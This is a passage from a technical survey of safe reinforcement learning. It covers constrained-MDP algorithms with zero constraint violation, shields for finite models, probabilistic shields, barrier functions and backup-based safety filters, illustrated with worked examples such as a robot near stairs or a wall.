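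This construction leaves no slack, because the limit equals the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve. If $J^* = 0.7$, for example, both are 0.3. The agent is within the limit only if it already behaves optimally, which it can't do before it has learned the transitions. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every CMDP without prior knowledge. It does not cover problems in which some policy costs strictly less than the limit and the agent has such a policy from the start.

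### Starting from a known safe policy

The largest slack that any policy can achieve on all constraints at once is the Slater margin,

$$\rho = \max_\pi \min_i \big(d_i - C_i(\pi)\big).$$

The margin $\rho$ is zero in Zheng's construction. Later algorithms require a positive $\rho$ and a known baseline policy that is strictly within every limit. The baseline has its own margin $\mu$, the smallest gap between a limit and the known bound on the baseline's cost, so $\mu \le \rho$. Stradi and colleagues note that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that can serve as the baseline. They also cite a proof that, without knowledge of such a baseline, no algorithm can both satisfy the constraints in every episode and have average regret that falls to zero, even in problems with a single state.

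These algorithms work in episodes of $H$ steps, and the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) introduced OptPess-LP, which has zero violation with high probability and regret that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. Like C-UCRL, it combines optimistic rewards with pessimistic costs, but it also has to allow for errors in the transition model. A model that underestimates the chance of entering a costly state will underestimate the expected cost of a dangerous route, even if the cost of every state is known exactly.

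*DOPE* (2021) adds a penalty to the estimated costs because optimism alone can select policies that are unsafe under the true transitions. The penalty raises the estimated costs of unexplored actions, which discourages the agent from trying them, so the algorithm compensates with a larger bonus on the estimated rewards.

DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, uses a smaller cost penalty than DOPE. DOPE assumes that each error in the transition model could change the remaining cost by as much as $H$. DOPE+ instead uses a bound on how much the cost can vary over the whole episode, so the main part of its penalty grows with $\sqrt{H}$ rather than $H$. DOPE+ first runs only the baseline, for on the order of $H^3S^2A/\mu^2$ episodes, so halving the baseline's margin $\mu$ makes this phase about four times as long.

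Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a modified version of Zheng's three-state problem, with 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes. Neither violated the limit, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The theorem's constants are very large for a test of this size. With three states, two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the main part of the DOPE+ penalty is still about 1.5 per step after 200,000 visits, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. No policy would pass with such a penalty, so the test presumably used smaller constants, which the safety theorem does not cover.

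### Mixing the baseline with an untested policy

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, starts exploring in the first episode. It also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the costs keep a fixed distribution. In each episode it computes a promising candidate policy under optimistic costs, then a pessimistic upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost. If $w$ is above the limit $d$, the algorithm picks the baseline for that episode with probability

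$$p = \frac{w - d}{w - \beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the upper bound on the baseline's cost. Otherwise it runs the candidate. With several constraints, it uses the largest $p$ that any of them requires.

Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline's expected cost is at most 6 and the candidate's is at most 14. The baseline then runs with probability $p = (14 - 10)/(14 - 6) = 0.5$, and the expected cost of the episode is at most $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 14 = 10$. As the agent collects data and the candidate's bound falls to 12, the baseline's probability falls to a third. Once the bound reaches 10, the candidate can run every time. If the baseline's bound were 9 instead of 6, a candidate with a bound of 14 could run in only 20% of episodes instead of 50%, so learning would be slower.

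The literature calls this a hard constraint because it applies to every episode, and an episode under the limit does not offset one over it. It is still a limit on expected cost, and the expectation includes the random choice between the two policies. In the example, half of the episodes run a policy whose expected cost may be as high as 14.

### How the margins affect regret

A poor baseline makes safe learning inefficient even if much safer policies exist. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) addresses this with MA-OPS, which first looks for a better baseline. In each round of the search, MA-OPS finds the policy with the largest margin under optimistic costs and uses that margin as an upper estimate of $\rho$. It then uses pessimistic costs to compute a lower bound on the same policy's margin. The search stops when either this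 lower bound or the original baseline's margin is at least half the upper estimate. During the search, the S-OPS mixing rule keeps every episode within the limit.

For example, if the upper estimate is 4 and the lower bound is 1.5, the search continues. If more data change these values to 3.2 and 1.7, the search stops because 1.7 is more than half of 3.2. The true Slater margin is at most 3.2, so the new baseline has at least half of the best possible margin. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline.

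The table compares the regret bounds for $\mu \le 1$. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, so the numbers show only the effect of the margins and do not predict the regret of an actual run.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret bound | With $\mu = 0.1$, $\rho = 1$, $K = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Fixed distribution | $\sqrt{K}/\mu + 1/\mu^2$ | 10,100 |
| DOPE+ | Fixed distribution | $\sqrt{K}/\mu + 1/\mu^2$ | 10,100 |
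| S-OPS, original analysis | Arbitrary changes | $\sqrt{K}/\mu^2$ | 100,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | Arbitrary changes | $\sqrt{K}/\mu$ | 10,000 |
| MA-OPS | Arbitrary changes | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(\mu\rho)$ | 1,010 |

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve the MA-OPS bound's dependence on $K$, $\mu$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of the proof compares two problems that are almost impossible to tell apart. In one, the expected cost of the most rewarding action equals the limit, and in the other it is about $1/\sqrt{K}$ higher. To be safe in the second problem, the agent must mix in less rewarding actions with a probability of order $1/(\rho\sqrt{K})$. It therefore has to do the same in the first problem, where this is unnecessary, and loses reward of order $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ over $K$ episodes.

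An engineer without a safe baseline has to accept some violation. CV-OPS, also from Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that some policy is strictly within the limits. It searches for one, breaking the limits along the way, and then switches to S-OPS. The bound on total violation does not grow with the number of episodes, but it is of order $1/\rho^4$, so it can be very large when the Slater margin $\rho$ is small.

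### A safe final policy compared with safe training

Sometimes only the final policy has to meet the limit, for instance when training takes place in a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) works out how many training episodes this takes. If the final policy may miss the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$, the number is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, the same as without a constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number is of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$. Both results match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

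The strict version takes $H^2/\rho^2$ times as many episodes, which is 100 times as many when $H = 30$ and $\rho = 3$. To be sure of meeting the limit, the algorithm trains with a limit lower by $\rho\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is 0.05 here if $\varepsilon = 1$. Its cost estimates must therefore be accurate to about 0.05 instead of about 1, and their error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes.

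The final policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, and the guarantee covers the mixture's average cost. Some of those policies may exceed the limit, so a user who draws one at random and keeps using it could end up with an unsafe policy. Individual training episodes may also exceed the limit, because Liu and colleagues measure violation during training in a way that lets episodes under the limit offset those over it.

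The policy an algorithm reports may also differ from the one it runs. Zhou and colleagues study problems with continuous states, where the agent must learn which features of a state matter. Their algorithm for hard violation needs to take extra random actions to learn these features. Its bound on total hard violation is of order $\sqrt{K}$ for the reported policies but $K^{7/8}$ for policies that include the random actions, which is the relevant bound for a physical robot.

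### Larger problems and limits on single steps

Linear programs become impractical when there are many states. DOPE+ has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step, so a problem with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps needs $10^{11}$ variables. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for linear CMDPs, where transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features of each state and action. Given a safe baseline and a single constraint, its algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm runs the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's cost is too uncertain.

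A limit per episode also lets the agent concentrate the cost in a few steps. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may use a lot of energy for a short time as long as the battery does not run out. For other harms, this is unacceptable. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the mean cost of each decision, so that a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another. If an episode has 20 steps and a total limit of 10, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on ten steps and 0 on the others is within the limit. Under a limit of 0.5 per step, the same policy exceeds the limit on ten steps.

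Their algorithm does not need a safe baseline, but it permits violations during learning and guarantees only that their total grows at most as $\sqrt{K}$. Keeping the state safe at every moment generally requires more knowledge of how the system moves.

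## Blocking unsafe actions in finite models

A designer with a finite model of the environment can work out in advance which actions could lead to failure, and block them while the agent runs. The safety filter that blocks them is called a shield, and it is computed from the model and a formal safety property. Because a shield checks actions rather than policies, its guarantee holds even when the agent has barely begun to learn.

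### Building a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct a shield. The designer first writes the safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. Some properties depend on the past as well as the current state. For example, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a submarine game in which the agent must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A 31-state automaton, in effect a counter, can track this rule. The designer pairs each state of the game with a state of the automaton and marks the pairs that break the rule as unsafe.

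The designer then needs a finite model of how the environment changes. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. For an absolute guarantee, the model also ignores probabilities. It lists every possible outcome of each action, and the shield must ensure safety whichever outcome occurs.

The following model describes a robot near a flight of stairs. Where a cell lists two states, the robot may slip and end up in the second one.

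| State | Advance | Wait | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Dock** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **2. Corridor** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **3. Wet floor** | 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| **4. Stair edge** | 5 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| **5. Fallen (unsafe)** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The computation works backwards from failure, starting with the set {5} and repeatedly adding any state where every action could lead into the set.

1. At the stair edge, every action could lead to state 5, so state 4 joins the set.
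2. On the wet floor, every action could lead to state 4, so state 3 joins.
3. In the corridor, waiting and retreating both avoid the set, so the computation stops.

The remaining states, 1 and 2, form the winning region, from which the robot can avoid a fall forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region. It allows every action in the dock and blocks only "advance" in the corridor.

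The computing time grows linearly with the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle billions of states. They also stress that the shield guarantees safety only in the model. If the corridor floor is also wet but the model omits this, the shield will let the robot wait there and slide towards the stairs. If the robot has to start on the wet floor, no shield can guarantee safety, so the designer has to relax the requirement.

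### Masking, replacing and projecting

Suppose the agent is in the corridor and would like to advance. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to intervene.

| Method | Effect in the corridor | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can choose only "wait" or "retreat" | A learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions |
| Replacement | The agent proposes "advance", and the robot performs a preset or random safe action, such as "retreat" | At least one known safe action in each state |
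| Projection | The robot performs the safe action closest to "advance". If the actions are speeds of +1, 0 and −1, this is "wait" | A meaningful distance between actions |

Several common algorithms have versions that support masking. Replacement works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning. If the agent proposes "advance" but the robot retreats instead, a naive program credits any reward that follows to "advance". Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the robot performed. Goodall and Belardinelli also assign each blocked action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative, so that the agent learns to stop proposing it.

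Krasowski and colleagues also published the first benchmark of all three methods. They trained agents with five learning algorithms on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. An action counted as safe if every state it could lead to was inside a precomputed invariant set. All three methods kept the systems safe, as the theory predicts when the model is right. Replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms, although it is the simplest method. Reducing the reward each time the safety check intervened improved performance further. Both tasks are small and involve holding a system steady, so the ranking may not apply to tasks such as navigation.

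### Limits on the risk of each action

An absolute shield treats a very unlikely slip the same as a likely one. Suppose the robot slips 10% of the time when it retreats or waits on the wet floor or at the stair edge. Retreating is the safest action in both places. At the stair edge, it carries a 10% risk of falling. On the wet floor, the robot falls only if it slips twice in a row, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Advancing from the corridor therefore carries a 1% risk of falling, provided the robot then takes the safest action at each step.

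A delta-shield allows actions whose risk, calculated in this way, is small enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library with the rule

$$\text{allow } a \text{ in } s \text{ if } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s') \le \delta,$$

where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from $s'$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the robot may step onto the wet floor but must then retreat. At the stair edge no action meets the threshold, so the library allows only the least risky one.

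Suppose the robot steps onto the wet floor and retreats to the corridor 100 times, with an independent 1% risk of falling on each trip. As in the earlier example of 100 episodes, the chance of no failure is about 37%, so the robot has about a 63% chance of falling at least once, even though the shield checks every action. The threshold limits the risk of one action followed by perfectly cautious behaviour, but the robot takes that risk repeatedly. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". This is correct for single actions, but for a whole run it holds in general only when $\delta = 0$.

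A delta-shield uses only the current state, but whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of failure, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. Taking the risky action once is acceptable, but taking it four times gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$.

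Delta-shields can still prevent many failures. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, testing shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Unshielded agents also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

Step limits that add up to at most the total allowed risk $\epsilon$ do give an overall guarantee, as in the recovery-based filter described earlier. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a similar theorem for finite models, again with a backup policy, and note that an equal split is usually too cautious. Splitting a total of 1% equally over 100 steps allows only 0.01% per step, so the shield would block even a single trip onto the wet floor, although its 1% risk is within the total. Their practical version instead carries unused risk forward.

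The theorem's conditions need one correction. They require the backup policy's risk from the start to be below $\epsilon$, but do not deduct this risk from the budget. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.9%. If the limits for later steps add up to almost 1%, the total risk can approach 1.9%. An engineer should therefore count both the backup policy's initial risk and the step limits against the budget.

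### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask whether a shield can keep both properties when the requirement is a total failure probability of at most $\nu$. Under their broad definition, a shield takes as input the agent's next proposed choice and the full history of the current run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions.

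They prove with a five-state model that no such shield exists in general. A robot starts in a hall and enters the left or right room with equal probability. Each room has a careful action, which always leads to the state "finished", and a reckless one, which always leads to the state "crashed". Let the limit be $\nu = 0.5$. A policy that is reckless in only one of the rooms crashes half the time, which is safe under this limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always crashes.

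Suppose the robot is in the left room and the agent proposes the reckless action.

- If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left, which is safe.
- If the shield allows it, the shield must block the reckless action in the right room, because otherwise a policy that is reckless in both rooms would always crash. It then interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right, which is also safe.

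Either way, the shield loses one of the two properties, because a failure probability depends on what the agent would do in both rooms, but each run reveals its behaviour in only one. The theorem holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, using a suitable five-state model for each.

A designer therefore has to give up either the guarantee of safety or the guarantee that no safe policy is blocked. The "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere outside the current run. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows the reckless action in both rooms. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It is always safe, but it blocks the reckless action in both rooms, and in their tests it was overly conservative.

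A "saturated" shield is a better compromise: it is safe, but could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left and another only on the right, so the designer has to choose between them. To approach saturation, Heck and colleagues start with an absolute shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add a choice to the allowed list only if the worst policy that the enlarged list permits still meets the limit. Choices early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for more useful ones later.

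The shield can also grow to allow more actions while the agent learns, but only between episodes. Suppose it could change during an episode and started by allowing no reckless action. In a run that led to the left room, it would allow the reckless action there, since allowing it in only one room keeps the risk at 50%. It would do the same in the right room for the same reason, so the agent would crash every time.

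Heck and colleagues tested the shields on several models with known transition probabilities. The table shows results from two of them for a "greedy" agent, trained without regard to safety. The corridor model is a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. In the power model, a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. Each entry gives the failure probability, then the share of actions that the shield allowed.

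| Shield | Corridor, limit 10% | Power, limit 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5%, all | 47.9%, all |
| Absolute | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 77.1% |
| Delta-shield (additive) | 0%, 2.0% | 47.9%, all |
| Built from a log | 10.0%, 20.2% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Built during learning | 10.0%, 20.4% | 1.0%, 79.0% |

The delta-shield was as strict as the absolute shield in one model and had no effect in the other. The constructed shields used almost exactly the permitted risk. They ran more than 700 checks per second and in most cases came close to their final permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps.

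### Letting the agent declare its risk budget

The impossibility result applies to shields that receive only the history and the next choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by requiring more information from the agent. They add a risk budget $q$ to each state. When the agent picks an action, it also declares a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

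$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable failure probability from $s'$. When the agent randomises between actions, the first condition applies to the average.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, since these average 0.5, and then act recklessly only in the left room. It can also do the reverse, but it cannot declare 1 for both rooms. Every policy that follows these rules is safe, and if $\beta$ is exact, the best of them earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original problem.

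Learning is harder with this method because the agent must choose budgets as well as actions. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with their step-limit method in four environments with known transitions, and the step-limit method earned more reward in all four. In a data-streaming task, for instance, its average return was −21.4, against −26.0 for the budget method. However, its measured safety rate in that task was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96%. The budget method also fell slightly short in another task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such gaps to sampling error.

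### Shields from learned models

All the guarantees so far assume the designer knows the model. A simple alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and use the estimates as if they were exact. If the robot has retreated from the stair edge 1,000 times without falling, the estimated risk is zero, so the shield will treat a fall as impossible.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) instead computes an interval for each transition probability. The shield then applies the budget rule above with the worst probabilities in those intervals. Each interval misses the true value with probability at most $\tau$. For an event that never occurred in $N$ trials, the upper end is $1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}$. With $\tau = 0.001$ and 1,000 retreats without a fall, the shield uses about 0.76% as the probability of a fall. After 10,000 such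 retreats, it uses about 0.08%.

If the model has $\psi$ transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. With 50 transitions and $\tau = 0.001$, this bound is 95%. In that case, with 95% confidence over the data, every policy that obeys the shield violates the safety property with probability at most $p$.

The claim rests on several assumptions.

- A finite model can capture everything relevant to safety, and its transition probabilities stay fixed.
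- The designer knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for any transition that can occur. In the second case, the data can rule out an unseen outcome. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and the observed outcomes have lower bounds that add up to 0.992, no room remains for another.
- The designer has samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took them from a simulator. Collecting them on a physical robot could cause the very accidents that the shield should prevent.
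- The intervals are narrow enough for some policy to meet the limit in the worst case. Otherwise, the method produces no shield.

In tests on three kinds of environment, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, the robust shields met the required safety level whenever the method could build them. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples. Robust shields earned less reward at first, but with more data they came close to the result for a fully known model. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, though. A policy that is safe in 95% of episodes would complete all 15 without a violation about 46% of the time, so the proof is much stronger evidence than these measurements.

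### Whether a filter limits final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter need not reduce an agent's final performance, although engineers often assume that filters make agents worse at their tasks. The theorem concerns failures that must never happen and has four main premises.

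- A perfect filter exists. It blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest invariant set free of failures, and leaves all other actions unchanged.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The transition probabilities and the reward function do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded.

Under these premises, the system stays safe throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards also converges with the filter. If the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with the filter, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter runs at deployment.

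In this argument, the filter is part of the environment. It leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still learn the best safe policy. No other policy can do better than that one, because the filter makes it safe too.

The staircase robot shows why permissiveness matters. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it spends in the corridor. The shield allows it to wait there, so it can earn 1 per step. A stricter filter that allowed only "retreat" in the corridor would be just as safe, but the robot would have to alternate between dock and corridor and earn half as much.

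In a finite model, the backward computation described above produces a perfect filter if the model lists exactly the outcomes that can occur. Listing an outcome that never happens can make the filter too strict, and omitting a possible one can make it unsafe. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

The main objection is that perfect filters are hard to obtain for larger systems. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their experiments with a simulated car had more than 40 observed variables, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version, which relied directly on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

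The other version simulated taking each proposed action and then following a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. Agents trained with this filter had no violations in five training runs on each of the two tasks, and they earned at least as much reward as agents trained without a filter. The filter is safe because it checks for a safe stop in simulation, but it may block safe actions when the learned backup policy is poor. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that this filter preserves the best achievable performance.

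## Keeping continuous systems inside a safe set

A shield stores the allowed actions for every state of a finite model. A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no list can cover them. Methods for continuous systems derive the allowed actions from the equations of motion instead.

### Building the constraints into the network

Projection has to solve an optimisation problem each time the policy acts. As a cheaper alternative, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks*, proposed a policy network that can output only allowed actions. The method assumes that the system moves according to

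$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + H(x_t)\,u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action, $f$ and $H$ are known functions, and the disturbance $w_t$ stays within known limits. The permitted states and the available actions must each form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Because the next state depends linearly on the action, the actions that keep it permitted under every disturbance also form a polytope. The safe actions are the overlap between this polytope and the available actions.

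Every point in a convex polytope is a weighted average of its corners $P_1, \dots, P_N$. The network therefore outputs one number $\lambda_i$ per corner, and its last layer turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$u_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\lambda_i P_i, \qquad \bar\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda_j}}.$$

Zheng illustrates this with a point that stays inside a unit square whatever numbers the network produces. Each action is added to the point's position. Both parts of the action must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum may be at most 1.5. From the centre, (0.5, 0.5), the safe actions form a square with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 on these corners give the action (0.1, 0.1). The point moves to (0.6, 0.6), and the safe actions shrink to a square with sides of 0.4.

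Finding the corners of the region where two polytopes overlap is hard in general. Zheng worked out rules by hand for each task and left high-dimensional systems to future work.

In the first test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The Vertex Network kept it there throughout training, even before the network had learned anything. A network trained only with a penalty learned to keep the pendulum within the limit most of the time, but not always. Zheng trained another network with a projection step and then removed the step. Without it, the pendulum left the safe range under the untrained network but not under the fully trained one.

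In the hovercraft test, by contrast, even the fully trained policy exceeded the tilt limit without its projection. The Vertex Network stayed within both limits Zheng tried, 0.25 and 0.01 radians, but reached the target only with the looser limit of 0.25.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Zheng notes that the safety requirement in a Vertex Network covers only the next step. Suppose a robot at position 0.9 m moves at 1 m/s towards a wall at 1 m, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². With steps of 0.05 seconds, every available action leaves the robot at about 0.95 m, so even full acceleration meets the requirement. But stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.5 m, and the robot has only 0.1 m. Even at full braking, it will be at 0.995 m after two steps and hit the wall during the third.

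At that point, no available action is safe. A Vertex Network then outputs the available action closest to the safe ones, which does not prevent the collision. Zheng assumes that the control problem has a solution for every disturbance, but a solution from the starting state does not help once the network has taken a different path. An assessor should therefore ask for proof that a safe action will always remain.

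### From stopping distance to a barrier function

An invariant set provides that proof. At full braking, a robot with speed $v$ towards the wall stops after $v$ seconds and covers $v^2/2$ metres. With position $p$, it can stop in time if

$$\frac{v^2}{2} \le 1 - p.$$

The states that satisfy this inequality, together with those where the robot is at or before the wall and not moving towards it, form an invariant set. Full braking keeps the stopping point $p + v^2/2$ constant, so the robot remains in the set until it stops, and it can then stand still. No larger set would work, because no action stops the robot sooner. At 0.9 m, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ m/s.

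A barrier function $h$ turns this set into a rule for choosing actions. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a system $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, the rule is

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Well inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. A sufficiently smooth policy that always obeys the rule therefore never leaves the set.

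For the robot, $h = 1 - p - v^2/2$ when $v > 0$. Its rate of change is $-v - vu = -v(1+u)$, and with $\alpha(h) = kh$ the rule becomes

$$u \le -1 + \frac{kh}{v}.$$

At 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, $h = 0.375$. With $k = 1$, the robot must brake at 0.25 m/s² or more. With $k = 4$, the upper limit on $u$ is 2, which exceeds the robot's maximum acceleration, so every action is allowed. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, only full braking is allowed, whatever $k$ is.

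The distance to the wall, $1 - p$, would not work as a barrier function here. Its rate of change is $-v$, which the current action cannot change, so no action could satisfy the rule if the system reached the wall while still moving toward it.

A safety filter applies the rule by picking the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. Since the rule is linear in $u$, finding this action is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists feasibility and deadlock as open problems for such filters. The program can become infeasible when a robot must avoid a wall ahead and a cart behind, because each rule may allow some actions while no action satisfies both. If the target lies behind the wall, the robot can deadlock by driving up to the wall and staying there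 forever.

The rule also assumes continuous control, but a computer holds each action for a short time. Suppose the robot is 0.001 m from the wall and moving towards it at 0.001 m/s. With $k = 4$, the rule allows full acceleration at that instant. If the computer holds that action for 0.05 seconds, the robot travels 0.0013 m and hits the wall. A certificate for a real controller therefore needs an extra margin or a proof that the control rate is high enough.

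### Reachability analysis and the cost of dimension

Few systems have a formula as simple as the robot's stopping distance. Reachability analysis can compute the largest invariant set without one. For each state, it finds the smallest safety margin along the future trajectory under the best possible control:

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; h_S\big(x(t)\big).$$

Here $h_S$ is the safety margin, which for the robot is its distance to the wall, $1 - p$. The largest invariant set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. From 0.9 m and 1 m/s, the robot can stop no earlier than 1.4 m, so $V = -0.4$. The barrier function above gives the same value, $1 - 0.9 - 0.5$. If there are disturbances, the computation treats them as an opponent trying to minimize the margin.

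The standard method solves a partial differential equation for $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, the robot's two dimensions need 10,000 points. A drone with ten state dimensions would need $10^{20}$ points, which would take 800 million terabytes to store at 8 bytes per point. Each further dimension multiplies the number of points by 100, so faster computers help little. The grid solution is also approximate, so a strict certificate has to account for the numerical error.

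Other methods search for a barrier function of a particular form. Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports that this approach too scales poorly and often finds sets much smaller than the largest one. A neural network can also represent a barrier function, but a solver must then check it.

### Simulating a recovery

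A backup policy lets a designer use an invariant set without computing the whole set in advance. The designer needs only a small invariant base set, such as the states near a stable hover, and a backup policy that can return the system to it. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting from that state, keeps the system safe for $T$ seconds and leaves it in the base set at the end. A computer tests a state by simulating this one recovery.

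The recoverable states form an invariant set for any backup policy that keeps the system in the base set once it is there. If the system starts in a recoverable state and follows the backup policy for one second, the rest of the recovery is still safe and ends in the base set, where the system can stay. The new state is therefore also recoverable.

A weak backup policy makes this set small. If the robot's backup policy brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to $v^2$. With 0.5 m left at a speed of 0.8 m/s, full braking would stop the robot in 0.32 m, but the backup policy needs 0.64 m, so the filter treats this safe state as unsafe. A short horizon also shrinks the set. With $T = 0.5$ seconds, even full braking can stop the robot only from speeds up to 0.5 m/s.

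Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters that use a backup policy.

- A backup barrier function changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the simulated recovery safe.
- Model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates one step of the learned policy followed by the backup policy. If the recovery fails, the backup policy takes over.
- Gatekeeper simulates many possible switching times and follows the learned policy for the longest time that still ends in a successful recovery.

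Suppose a car is about to steer around an obstacle, and its backup policy brakes in a straight line. As the car approaches, one more step would leave too little room to brake, so MPS stops it. Gatekeeper can simulate the whole manoeuvre, braking only after the car has passed the obstacle, and let the car continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never overrides the learned policy where MPS would let it act.

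### PS2-RL: learning the recovery

Engineers usually design backup policies by hand, which often leaves the recoverable set small. PS2-RL, a method by Yun and colleagues, instead trains a neural network as the backup policy. The method has three components.

1. **A certified base set.** Near an equilibrium, a linear controller keeps the system inside a small ellipsoid. The designer proves that this ellipsoid is invariant and lies within the safety limits, and that the controller never demands more than the motors can deliver.
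2. **A learned recovery policy.** Outside the base set, a network steers the system back. During training it earns $\beta^N$ for reaching the base set safely in $N$ steps and nothing otherwise. With $\beta = 0.92$, a recovery in 10 steps earns 0.43 and one in 20 steps earns 0.19, so the network learns to recover quickly.
3. **A projection layer.** A second network learns the actual task. Its last layer replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the backup barrier conditions.

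The barrier function for the last component is the smallest margin along the simulated recovery,

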